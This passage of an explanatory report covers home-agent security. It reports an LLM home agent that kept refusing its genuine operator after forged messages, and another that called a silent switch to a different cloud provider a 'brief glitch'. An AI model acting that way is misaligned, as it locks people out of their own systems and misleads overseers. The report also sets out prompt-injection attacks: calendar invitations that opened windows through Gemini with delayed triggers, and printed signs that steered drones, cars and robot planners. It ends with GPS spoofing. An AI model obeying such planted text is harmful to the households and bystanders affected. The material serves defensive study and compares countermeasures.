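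Azdoufal doubts that DJI discovered the flaw without help, but DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company found it before two outside researchers reported it. DJI also told The Verge that nearly all the activity it had identified came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". DJI later said it had found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. Both statements can be true, but outsiders cannot independently check either.

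The missing permission was one of several flaws. The PIN bypass still worked after the February patches, and The Verge withheld details of another problem it considered worse. According to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026), DJI fixed the PIN problem by late February and paid a researcher $30,000 for a single discovery. DJI did not name the researcher, but Azdoufal showed The Verge the payment email.

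The Romo had passed several security assessments before any of this came out. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* lists 2025 certificates under the European consumer standard ETSI EN 303 645 and the EU's radio equipment rules, along with the highest rating from the American testing company UL Solutions. The page describes checks on default passwords, software updates and the device's program code. Such checks are useful, but even a vacuum with no flaws exposes its owner if the broker gives its messages to strangers. In a 2026 penetration test, the German firm TÜV SÜD tried to break into a newer model and the DJI Home app and found no problem above low risk. DJI's summary of the test doesn't mention the broker.

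Two newer features would limit the damage from another mistake on the servers. The first, promised on the same page, is end-to-end encryption. Strictly, that term means only the owner's phone and the vacuum hold the keys, but the page does not specify who holds them. If the strict meaning applies, a stranger who subscribed to the wrong topic would receive unreadable data. DJI's employees could not read it either, which would address a concern about their access that the security researcher Kevin Finisterre raised with The Verge. The second feature is Local Data Mode, listed as "coming soon", which DJI says will process everything on the vacuum without uploading video or maps. TechRadar's *DJI's second-gen Romo robot vacuum*, published on 4 September 2026, reported that the mode cuts the new model's internet connection entirely. That would end remote snooping, but the owner could no longer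 start the vacuum from the office.

### Three agents in one home

A Romo follows its owner's orders and its own cleaning program. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a home where language models decide which orders to send. The researchers used this installation every day to automate the home and coordinate their research.

Three agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. "Rupert" coordinated the other two and used the model Claude Opus 4.6. It ran on a Mac mini that also hosted the MQTT broker. "Percy" ran on an Android phone and used Gemini 3.1 Pro. "Jeeves" ran on a small Intel computer, used GPT-5.2 and passed orders to Home Assistant, a widely used home automation program. Home Assistant controlled five lamps, three switches, a camera, two motion sensors, a speaker and a microphone; the home had no connected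 lock.

A home agent system can use a cloud, local or mixed design. In a cloud design, the agent runs in a company's data centre, and sensor readings and commands cross the internet. A local design keeps the agents and the broker at home, so an attacker has to break into a machine there, but there is no central point for enforcing rules. A mixed design leaves quick actions to local machines and sends difficult reasoning to the cloud. It has the weaknesses of both other designs unless its builders separate the parts carefully.

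Zhan and colleagues call their installation local, but all three models ran in the cloud, so by their own definitions it was closer to the mixed design. They recorded ten minutes of traffic at Jeeves's computer, covering 50 published messages, 200 sensor readings and 30 light commands, and none of it went to an outside address. That result covers only messages between the machines in the home, and a model in the cloud still has to receive the data it reasons about.

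### The time available to stop an order

The team timed 150 orders to switch a light, from the moment an agent sent each order until Home Assistant confirmed the result.

| Stage | Mean | 95% of orders within |
|---|---|---|
| Agent publishes the order to the broker | 36.4 ms | 38 ms |
| Home Assistant reads the device's current state | 28.6 ms | 31 ms |
| Home Assistant switches the light | 27.6 ms | 64 ms |
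| Home Assistant confirms the new state | 24.1 ms | 31 ms |
| Whole sequence | 116.7 ms | 152 ms |

They compare the total with the time a door lock takes to move its bolt, which they say is about 500 milliseconds, and with the one or two seconds a motorised valve takes. An automatic monitor that detects the order after 117 milliseconds would have about 383 milliseconds left to stop the bolt. At the average speeds in the table, publishing a counter-order and having Home Assistant carry it out takes 64 milliseconds, which leaves roughly 320 for the decision. A simple rule can run in that time, but a person or a large model in the cloud generally cannot respond that quickly. Even a simple rule is too slow for solid-state relays, electronic switches that act in under five milliseconds.

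The lock's timing in this comparison is only an estimate, because the researchers timed lamps. A real lock might respond more slowly to its first command, and it might not accept a reversal while its bolt is moving. Home Assistant could not confirm that a door was unlocked until the bolt had moved, so the last stage would take far longer than 24 milliseconds, and the monitor would have to work from the order itself instead of waiting for confirmation.

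Zhan and colleagues note that a forged order can unlock a door faster than anyone could intervene. They also call this action irreversible, but a householder can lock the door again. The irreversible harm begins when someone walks in, which may be minutes later or, if an accomplice is waiting outside, within seconds. A phone alert could be useful in the slower case.

### Forged orders and an agent that stopped listening

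Each message between the agents included its sender, time, type and an identifying number. The researchers checked 100 ordinary commands and found every field complete. They then acted as an attacker who already had access to the broker, for example through a stolen phone or a malicious add-on for one of the agents. The broker accepted all four messages they tried: one with no sender, one with a false sender, a copy of an earlier command, and an order published directly to a safety-critical topic.

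The sender's name was only text that the sender had typed, so even a complete log could not prove who had given an order, and a rogue program could blame another agent. The humans who supervised the system followed it through the messaging app Telegram, which showed copies that the agents sent to a separate monitoring topic. A rogue program could write straight to an agent's inbox without sending a copy, so the supervisors would see a normal conversation with the dangerous order missing.

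After the forgery tests, Rupert began to refuse commands from its real operator. The model had read a series of obviously forged messages and could not tell them from genuine ones on the same channel, so it treated the whole channel as compromised. A human administrator had to confirm through Telegram that the operator was genuine before Rupert would cooperate again. An attacker could use this to lock a household out of its own system, even if the system never carried out a forged order.

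Zhan and colleagues consider this failure specific to language-model agents, because an ordinary program would not decide to distrust a channel based on the content of its messages. It resembles an older trick in which someone deliberately enters wrong passwords until a website locks out the real user. But the designer of a fixed lockout rule knows in advance how many failures will trigger it, and nobody had set such a number for Rupert. The researchers report an episode they observed while running the system, so it doesn't show how often other models would react this way. Refusing was also a defensible choice given the information Rupert had, but it needed a way to verify the genuine orders.

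The agents also lost track of each other when there was no attacker. They copied whole task descriptions into their messages instead of pointing to one shared file, and within minutes the copies differed. One agent took part in an experiment over MQTT while its own Telegram session had no record of the experiment. The team then kept a shared, versioned record of the system's state, and later assigned its upkeep to another agent that could watch the traffic but held no credentials for any device.

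### A silent switch to another provider

The researchers next sent Percy 109 kilobytes of sensor data, which they say was more than its model could handle. The model failed, and the framework automatically passed the work to Anthropic's cloud service. Percy reported a "brief glitch". The household received no notice of the switch, and the MQTT messages looked the same as before. Only a recording of network traffic revealed the change, showing ten lookups of Anthropic's address, up from none.

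Zhan and colleagues describe the failed model as local, but they list Percy's model as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which runs in Google's data centres, and write that the agents' model calls went to cloud providers. The household's sensor data may therefore have moved from one company's cloud to another's rather than leaving the home for the first time. Either way, a company that the household had not chosen for that task received the data, and an attacker could cause this by sending the agent too much to read. The researchers propose that a system should either block such a switch for sensitive data or log it.

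### Thirty-five seconds out of reach

Percy's phone could also drop off the network. When the team turned off the phone's Wi-Fi, it took 35.7 seconds to reconnect to the broker through a USB cable. Restoring the network connection and the private tunnel between the machines took nearly all of that time. In a separate test of 50 reconnections, MQTT itself needed about nine milliseconds.

During the gap, nobody could monitor the phone or order it to stop, and its log entries arrived late. An attacker who can jam Wi-Fi could cause such a gap at a chosen moment. The danger is limited because Percy normally gave its orders through the same broker it could no longer reach. It is greater for an agent that controls devices another way, such as a second phone the team added later, which tapped through manufacturers' apps as a person would. The researchers also acknowledge that this kind of USB connection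 is a developer tool. A phone that switched to a mobile network would probably be out of reach for less time.

### Does architecture matter more than the model's safeguards?

Zhan and colleagues conclude from these results that security depends more on where agents run and how they connect than on any safeguard in the model or its instructions. In their comparison, a well-guarded cloud agent still sends about 65 kilobytes of household context to outside servers, while an unguarded local agent sends none and leaves time for a monitor to intervene.

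Part of this argument is convincing. A forged order can go straight to Home Assistant without passing through a model, and then the model's training makes no difference. The Romo case supports this, because careful model behaviour could not have made up for a broker that gave one customer everyone's messages.

The experiment does not support ranking architecture above model safeguards, though. That would require running the same attacks against several architectures, with and without model safeguards, and comparing the damage. The team worked with one small home, one broker and one set of network software, and it tested no model safeguards. It also left out prompt injection because it considered the problem independent of architecture, but model safeguards matter most against those attacks. If an agent obeys a hostile email, its order still comes from the right machine with the right credentials,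 and a local broker delivers it as reliably as a cloud broker would.

The comparison of data sent also has problems. The researchers say the cloud and local workloads did not match, and the 65 kilobytes came from ten calls to a cloud model, while the local figure excluded such calls. In any case, the amount of data sent outside the home is a measure of privacy and is little help in judging whether a stranger can unlock the door.

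DJI's broker ran in the cloud and the Imperial College broker ran on a Mac mini, but both let a client with a valid login use topics that should have been closed to it. Neither broker checked whether the client had permission to use those topics, and moving the software from one place to the other would not have added that check. Zhan and colleagues take a similar view elsewhere in their paper, where they write that defences are needed for both the network and the model.

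### Controls, and what each one stops

Zhan and colleagues recommend several controls but built none of them, so their test did not measure how well these would work. The techniques for securing messages are standard in industrial systems and should also work in a home.

A signed command carries a short tag that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key:

tag = HMAC(secret key, sender + command + counter)

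HMAC is a standard function that computes a tag from a message and a secret key, and nobody can work out the tag without the key. The receiver repeats the calculation and refuses the order if the tags differ. Someone without the key who changes "lock" to "unlock", or "Percy" to "Rupert", cannot produce the matching tag. This would have stopped the test messages with a missing or false sender. Rupert could also have discarded the forgeries and continued to obey its operator. Each agent needs its own key, because with a shared key any agent could pose as any other. Whoever checks an HMAC tag must hold the key that produced it, so a broker that checked every message would hold every key. Public-key signatures avoid this, because the checker needs only a public key, which cannot produce signatures.

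An attacker can record a signed order and send it again, because the copy still carries a valid tag. The counter in the formula prevents this kind of replay. If the lock has carried out order number 412, it rejects any order numbered 412 or lower, so an attacker who recorded Monday's "unlock" cannot use it again on Thursday. A random number that the receiver accepts only once also prevents replay.

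Permissions for each device limit what a valid login can reach. The broker keeps a list of the topics on which each client may publish or subscribe, and refuses everything else, including a request for `#`. The Romo lacked this control. Signed commands would have kept Azdoufal from steering other people's vacuums, but he could still have read their floor plans, because reading requires no command. In the Imperial College home, permissions would have blocked the order sent straight to a safety-critical topic. Permissions also limit what a thief can do with a stolen phone. A thief with Percy's phone has Percy's key and can sign orders correctly, but if Percy may only read motion sensors and switch lamps, so may the thief. The broker should also check permissions again when it delivers a stored message, to deal with the problem that the researchers reported to OASIS.

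An agent that someone has fooled still sends properly signed orders within its permissions. An automatic monitor can stop some of these by applying fixed rules to the order itself, for example that the front door stays locked at night unless a resident confirms on a separate device. The monitor works best between the agents and the devices, where it can check each order before a device acts on it. In this home, Jeeves's computer would be the natural place for it, provided that the monitor runs separately from the agent and that no other program can send orders to Home Assistant. The monitor must examine every order that reaches the devices, not just the copies that agents choose to send to a monitoring topic. If it also has to stop the other agents, it should publish one message to a topic that they all follow. In the team's measurements, a single broadcast took 35 milliseconds however many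 agents received it, while separate messages to four agents took 55 milliseconds.

Delaying risky actions helps when the network is unstable. An agent that has just lost its connection, or keeps losing it, can wait to unlock a door until it is back in contact with the monitor. Orders should also expire, so that one held in a queue for half a minute does not take effect after the situation has changed. Zhan and colleagues suggest the delay but note that nobody has yet explored how to build network conditions into an agent's planning. If every action were delayed, an attacker with a Wi-Fi jammer could stop them all, including those that keep people safe. Whether to delay an action has to depend on the harm that waiting would cause. Unlocking the door for a delivery can wait a minute, but a valve that shuts off leaking gas should close at once, on a signal from its own detector, whether or not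 the network is working.

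## Calendar invitations and printed signs that machines take as orders

Signed commands and permissions keep strangers from sending orders to a household's devices, but they do not help when an agent with the right permissions follows instructions in text written by a stranger. The Imperial College researchers did not test this attack, called prompt injection, but other teams have tried it on Google's assistant, on drones and vehicles, and on the software that plans a robot arm's movements. The attackers could deliver their instructions in a calendar invitation or on a sheet of paper, without a password.

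### Why a language model mixes up data and instructions

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The sequence contains the developer's rules, the user's request and any material that the assistant has fetched, such as an email, and the model computes its next words from all of it. Developers label the parts and train the model to give priority to the rules and the user. This training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in an email, but it cannot guarantee that the model won't.

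The programmer Simon Willison coined the term prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website that pastes a visitor's name into a database command may run a command that the visitor typed instead of a name. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database treats anything the visitor types as a value. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) trace both attacks to a failure to separate commands from data, but they think the comparison understates the danger. SQL injection mostly harms the database, while an injected prompt can use every tool and permission the assistant has. A language model may also respond differently to the same text each time, which makes a fix hard to test.

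It is also hard to decide where to separate data from instructions. A hotel might email a guest to ask him to confirm his booking by Friday. That request is data if he asks his assistant to summarise the email, but it becomes a task if he asks the assistant to deal with his inbox. An assistant that never acted on anything it read would be safe from this attack but of little use to him.

Someone reading a model's answers on a screen can notice an absurd one and ignore it, but if the model sends a command to a window motor, the window opens whether or not anyone has read the command.

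### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistant on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. Gemini has a central model, the orchestrator, which plans each task and assigns parts of it to specialised agents. One agent reads the calendar, another handles email, and a third operates home devices through Google Home. As a precaution, Google let only the orchestrator start an agent. Each agent returned only its output, not its working material.

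The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions to the assistant. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, provided that the victim's calendar accepted the invitation. When the victim later asked Gemini about upcoming events, the calendar agent read the titles and returned them to the orchestrator, so the planted text became part of the conversation that the orchestrator worked from. Isolating the agents did not prevent this, because the text travelled in the output that they were supposed to share.

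Nothing in the home had moved yet, because the planted text tied the action to an ordinary word from the user, such as "thanks". When the user read the list of meetings and thanked the assistant, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. Brodt and colleagues explain that attackers use this delay to get around plan-then-execute, a design that stops an assistant from changing its plan once it has read untrusted material. The user's next message starts a new plan while the planted text is still in the conversation.

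The delay also turned the user's reply into the trigger. The user did not know that an action was pending, so the reply could not serve as a check on it. Someone reading the conversation log could still think a human was in the loop, because the assistant acted after the user wrote a message. Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack because it requires the victim to act, but only in a way that most people do several times a day.

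### Fourteen scenarios and how the team rated them

The paper presents all 14 of its scenarios as demonstrated, but it relies on another researcher's earlier work for the disinformation scenario. For the worm, it argues only that the attack on email could be extended to spread itself.

| Scenarios | Risk without defences | Risk with the team's proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Opening windows, streaming video of the user, copying emails, spreading as a worm | Critical | Medium |
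| Copying meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user, offensive messages | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting appointments, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 scenarios, or 71%, are rated high risk or worse without defences. The paper gives 73%, perhaps because the team counted the video attack twice, having carried it out by both invitation and email.

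The team adapted its ratings from a cybersecurity standard for cars. Each rating combines the worst harm that an attack could do with its likelihood, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. A typical attack here needs only a laptop (3), the skills of a computing graduate (2) and the victim's email address (2). The attacker can strike at any time (3) after less than a day's preparation (3), and the victim only has to do something routine (2):

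(3 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

Anything from 2.4 upward counts as "very likely". For an assistant with the proposed defences, the researchers assumed that an attacker would need doctoral-level skill in AI, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. This lowers the average to 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". The researchers estimated these scores without testing them. If an attacker needed only a few weeks, the average would be 1.33, and the risk from an attack that opens the windows would be high again.

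One proposed defence runs the request twice, once with the outside material and once without. If the assistant would open the windows only in the run that includes the invitation, the invitation caused the action, and the assistant asks the user before doing anything. The comparison does not depend on recognising hostile wording. It would also interrupt the hotel guest who wants the assistant to act on his email, though one extra question is a minor inconvenience.

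### Google's defences since 2025

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. According to its statement in the paper, Google then began requiring confirmation for sensitive actions, including controlling devices, tightened its handling of links, and added classifiers that look for injected instructions. All users had these protections before the paper was published. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in the statement, although the researchers had filmed them working on the live product.

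Google described five layers of defence in a post, among them the classifiers, the confirmations and notices telling users about attacks it has handled. Within a year, security companies had found ways around some of these defences. Miggo Security hid a prompt in the description of a calendar invitation and could make Gemini reveal private meeting data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, said that Gemini could still be manipulated into bypassing active security warnings despite Google's earlier changes, Android Authority reported. Google has since blocked this attack. It took data and did not operate anything in a home, but it again required only a carefully worded invitation, which casts doubt on the assumption that attackers would now need a cluster of processors.

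Captain (2026) points out in *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* that Google Calendar often still adds invitations as soon as they arrive. Users can change a setting so that an event appears only after they respond to the email. This closes one route for injected prompts, but Fadilpašić (2026) reported in June, in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications to take over your*, that phone notifications could also carry them.

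In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, an April post from Google's security team, Gavish (2026) writes that prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". He separates defences that follow fixed rules, such as confirmations and limits on which tools may run one after another, from classifiers that Google retrains on new attacks. Staff can change the fixed rules quickly in response to a new attack. Gavish says that training has made Gemini better at ignoring injected instructions, but he gives no success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many attacks still get through. The fixed rules matter most for home devices, because a window that opens only after the user confirms will stay shut even if every classifier misses the attack.

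### Signs that steer drones and cars

A robot with a camera can read planted text without access to a calendar or inbox. Robot builders have begun to use vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to handle situations that their training data did not cover. The model writes a decision in words, such as "brake", and a conventional controller carries it out. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs in the camera's view to change that decision.

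The researchers tested three tasks on driving photographs and simulated scenes. In the emergency landing task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a dangerous one. In the driving task, a car had to use six camera images to choose its next action, for example while pedestrians crossed in front of it. In the tracking task, a drone had to find a particular police car among other vehicles. The researchers then printed signs for a small robotic vehicle that was supposed to stop behind another vehicle.

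Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot touch the vehicle, break into its computer or alter the camera feed, and who does not know how the model works inside. The attacker does know the vehicle's task and the builder's standing instructions to the model, and can query the same model beforehand. Burbano and colleagues say that such instructions often leak or appear in product documentation. Anyone can buy access to a commercial model, so only the instructions would be hard to get, and a builder should not rely on keeping them secret.

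The table gives the average share of images for which the model chose what the attacker wanted. GPT-4o is a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B is a smaller model that anyone can download.

| Task | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking: accept the wrong car | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Driving: take the attacker's chosen action | 81.8% | 54.7% |
| Landing: choose the dangerous roof | 72.8% | 66.4% |
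| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle: keep going | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign beside the route: keep going | 92.5% | 42.1% |

The team's best reported result for tracking is 95.5%. With GPT-4o, signs prepared on one set of images worked almost as well on new images, so the attacker does not have to predict the exact view. InternVL's figures partly reflect its own mistakes, since in the three main tasks it gave the attacker's answer for about 15% to 29% of images with no sign.

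These percentages are for decisions, not crashes. Even with the real vehicle, the team evaluated the attack using photographs taken in different positions and lighting. The drone did fly in a separate simulation. It always landed on the safer roof when there was no sign, but went to the dangerous roof in 92% of runs when there was one.

In one test on the real vehicle, GPT-4o's explanation included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by the sign as a reason to think doing so was safe. Better image recognition would not have helped, because the model had already identified the obstacle.

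### Why a plain sign often failed

When the researchers first held up simple signs at a crossing, the driving system still stopped for the pedestrians. They then changed only the colours of one of the failed signs, and the car drove on. They therefore used software to search for effective wording, and then for an appearance that worked across several images.

The wording of the signs mattered more than their appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded in 25.5% of cases, and adjusting the colours raised this to 72.8%, but adjusted colours with poorly chosen words reached only 6.3%. In the tracking task, good wording alone achieved 86.5%. A company whose drone ignored a few obvious signs in a test would therefore learn little about its real risk. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked in the driving task, so a passer-by might see one and not understand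 it.

The signs for tracking and landing carried false claims about which car was in the drone's view or which roof was safe, rather than orders in the strict sense. Telling a model to ignore instructions in the scene may therefore not protect it from them. A false marking on a car could also deceive a police officer, but almost any human driver would see the pedestrians and disregard the driving sign.

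### Paper notes on a sorting table

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ordinary printed notes work as attacks when nobody has tuned them. The planner had to put fruit in a blue basket, vegetables in a green one and everything else in a red one, while a note lay below the baskets. The team photographed three arrangements of the table with 20 different hostile notes and one harmless greeting, then gave each photograph to three models with three versions of the operator's command. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials. The models only returned plans, and no robot arm carried them out.

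The hostile notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The greeting never changed the outcome, so the effect came from the content of the hostile notes. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. The most successful were written as if they came from an operator or a safety system, and they worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command.

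A more detailed command gave less protection. Gemini followed the notes in 41.2% of trials when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule, compared with 21.3% when the command named only the blue basket. Notes that proposed a different sorting rule had an effect only when the command contained a rule they could replace.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so these models had read the text and given it more weight than the operator's command. Qwen usually resisted without mentioning the note, and Samarakoon and colleagues suspect that it attended less to text in the scene. A more conspicuous note might therefore remove much of Qwen's advantage.

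### Three defences, tested against notes that did not adapt

The simplest defence was a warning added to the model's instructions, telling it to ignore any text in the scene. In the second, a two-stage check, the model first produced a plan. The team then sent the image, the command and the plan to the same model in a fresh conversation and asked whether the plan followed the command. The third, text masking, used software to find writing in the image and cover it with a plain colour before the model received the picture.

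| Hostile notes that still succeeded | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the instructions | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Two-stage check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Text masking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The warning prevented 75% to 100% of successful attacks, the two-stage check prevented 85% to 100%, and masking prevented all of them. The warning is less reliable than its average suggests, because GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time the command spelled out the sorting rule.

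Masking never failed in 5,400 trials, but the evidence is weaker than that number suggests. The trials all used the same 20 notes, and the ten repeats of each case were nearly identical. The researchers did not design the notes to defeat the defences, and they leave such attempts to future work. In the drone landing task, tuning only a sign's appearance nearly tripled its success rate, and an attacker could use the same kind of tuning against a defended robot.

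An attacker would have to get past each defence in a different way. The warning is only more text in the same sequence, so the model may follow the note instead. The two-stage check is stronger because it asks a narrower question, but the second conversation includes the same image, so one note might mislead the model both times. Only masking removes the hostile text, and it depends on the detection software finding every piece of writing that the model can read. A builder could use all three, since an attack would then have to get past the detector and mislead the model twice. Brodt and colleagues recommend layers for the same reason. They found that the attacks in at least 21 of 36 documented studies and incidents went through four or more separate stages, which leaves several places to stop an attack.

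### Robots that have to read

Masking text suits the sorting table because fruit has no labels. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that it could impair robots that identify warehouse shelves, kitchen packages or medicines. A car that masked all text would miss road signs and might also mask part of a pedestrian with a slogan on his shirt. Unlike a street, a warehouse has a fixed layout, so it can make an exception for shelf labels in known positions, which would leave an attacker only those positions to tamper with.

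Checking who wrote a sign has similar limits. Burbano and colleagues accept that a home device can take instructions only from members of the household, but a car must respond to road workers it has never encountered and cannot identify. They conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and mission. They do not test a way of doing this, and the obvious way is to use the same model that the sign misled.

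A partial solution, which neither team tested, would be to treat signs differently depending on the action they call for. A car could obey any instruction to stop, whoever gives it, but never let a sign overrule a detected pedestrian or obstacle. Pranksters could then halt cars with a piece of cardboard, as activists in San Francisco did with traffic cones, but that is less harmful than a car driving into a crossing full of people.

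### When a person's approval helps

Google's main rule for home devices is to ask the user before acting. This works well for opening a window, because the action is rare and can wait a minute, and the householder knows whether she wants it. For her answer to mean anything, fixed software should write the request, since planted text can shape one that the assistant drafts. The request should state exactly which device will move and what outside material the assistant had just read.

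Her answer should also count only for that one action. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒* (2026) reports that SafeBreach, the security company where one of the Gemini researchers works, found that Gemini could mistake a user's reply for consent to a sensitive action, including one on home devices. Google mitigated the flaw in November 2025, three months after SafeBreach reported it. A separate button for each action would avoid the ambiguity of a spoken or typed "yes".

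Approval is less practical for machines that act quickly or often. A car at 30 km/h covers 25 metres in the three seconds a remote worker might need to read and answer a question. A car standing at a crossing can wait, but a fleet that asked about every puzzling sign would soon create a queue of requests, as happened during the San Francisco blackout. A sorting arm that places an item every three seconds would need 1,200 approvals an hour, and people would give them without reading the requests.

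If its radio link works, a drone that must land soon may have a minute to spare for an operator to check the site. She then needs the camera picture, which shows the people on the roof, rather than the model's statement that the roof is safe. The model's explanation could still serve as a warning. A supervisor who read the explanations in the sorting study would have found the note mentioned in nearly every successful attack. But none of the 20 notes included an instruction to hide the note's influence, and an attacker who expected a supervisor would have reason to add one.

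Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, but only as a last resort, and they gave it no credit in their ratings because it leaves prevention to the user. It would not help someone who is asleep. They also recommend a way to reverse each action, which could switch off a boiler that is heating an empty flat but could not take back a video that a stranger has already watched.

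When harm comes too quickly for these measures, the machine needs a safeguard that does not depend on interpreting text. A distance sensor connected directly to the brakes could have stopped the small vehicle short of the obstacle, whatever the model decided. It could not have kept the drones from choosing the wrong roof or the wrong car, because landing on roofs and following cars are their normal tasks. An attacker can also deceive such a sensor by feeding it a false signal.

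## False navigation signals: ships, aircraft and drones that trust a wrong position

Anyone with a suitable transmitter within radio range can deceive a satellite navigation receiver without a password, a planted instruction or any contact with the machine. Ships, aircraft and drones steer by these receivers, and their supervisors usually look at a map that shows the position from the same receiver.

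### How a receiver finds its position

Navigation receivers use satellite constellations such as the American Global Positioning System (GPS) and Europe's Galileo. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own orbit. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* explains that the receiver measures how long each signal takes to arrive. Multiplying that time by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite. A signal from 20,000 km away takes about 0.07 seconds.

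Three distances would fix a position if the receiver had a perfect clock. It has a cheap one, and an error of one microsecond changes every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown, beside latitude, longitude and height:

measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

Each satellite supplies one such equation, so four satellites are enough. With more than four, the receiver can also check whether the extra equations agree with the answer.

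### Jamming, spoofing and the limits of encryption

A jammer transmits noise on the satellites' frequency so that the receiver can't pick out their signals. This takes little power, because the signals are extremely weak when they arrive. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, compares their strength to that of a couple of light bulbs. A spoofer transmits imitation satellite signals with the timing they would have at another place, so the receiver calculates that it is there.

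Military operators often combine jamming with false signals. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, describes the sequence in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*. Strong jamming makes the receiver lose the true satellites, so it searches for any signal that resembles theirs. It then finds the false signals, which are stronger than the jamming, and begins to use them.

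A jammed receiver usually shows that it has lost its position, while a spoofed one may show a false position and give no warning. For this reason, IATA, the airlines' trade association, rates spoofing as the greater safety risk in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026).

Encrypting the link between a drone and its operator does not protect the drone from false satellite signals, which arrive through a different antenna. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) point out in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* that civilian GPS signals are typically neither encrypted nor authenticated. If the drone accepts false signals, it computes a false position and sends it to the operator over the encrypted link.

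### The Texas demonstrations of 2012 and 2013

Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin gave two early public demonstrations of attacks using false GPS signals. In one, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June 2012, they targeted a small helicopter drone hovering under its autopilot. The false signals made the drone appear to be rising, so the autopilot made it descend. A safety pilot took manual control shortly before the drone would have hit the ground.

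A year later the team brought a transmitter aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the captain's consent. They broadcast signals that matched the genuine ones, then raised the power until the yacht's receiver followed theirs instead. They then slowly shifted the position the receiver reported. The bridge display showed the yacht drifting off its track, so the crew corrected the course. Each correction took the yacht further off course, but the display showed it returning to the planned line and no alarm sounded.

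Both attacks were careful and aimed at one vehicle. Most interference since then has been much cruder and has covered whole regions.

### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

On 10 May 2025 the *MSC Antonia*, a 304-metre container ship sailing from Marsa Bashayer in Sudan to Jeddah in Saudi Arabia, ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, close to its destination. It stayed there for more than five weeks, and Raymaker and colleagues estimate that salvage and disruption cost millions of dollars.

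The evidence for GPS interference in the area is strong. The day before, the British navy's shipping information service, UKMTO, had reported several hours of it in the Red Sea (Schuler, 2025, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*). Large ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which regularly sends their GPS position to other vessels. The *Antonia*'s broadcast positions jumped about, and Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) records one some 80 km inland.

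It is less certain that the interference caused the grounding. The "confirmation" in Schuler's headline came from Pole Star Global, a ship-tracking company that examined the AIS data, and another tracking company, Windward, had reached a similar conclusion. MSC had not publicly confirmed the cause when Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. Shipping Telegraph reported the same explanation in *MSC Antonia still stranded after running aground off Jeddah* but could not verify it.

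AIS data show what the ship's receiver computed, but not which instruments the officers were looking at or why they steered as they did. A gradual deception like the one on the yacht seems unlikely, because the jumps were crude and no officer would follow a chart that put the ship in the desert. The jumps could still have left the crew without a usable position among the shoals, or distracted them at a bad moment. Steve Bomgardner of Pole Star called the incident "unsophisticated" and said it highlighted the need for good watchkeeping. A casualty investigation that interviewed the crew and examined the ship's voyage recorder would provide stronger evidence than either company's analysis.

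Raymaker and colleagues add that ships had shown the same pattern at the same location in January 2025. They cite others for the cause of the grounding, so their study does not independently confirm it, but it does show that the hazard was detectable months earlier.

### Confirmed interference, suspected causes

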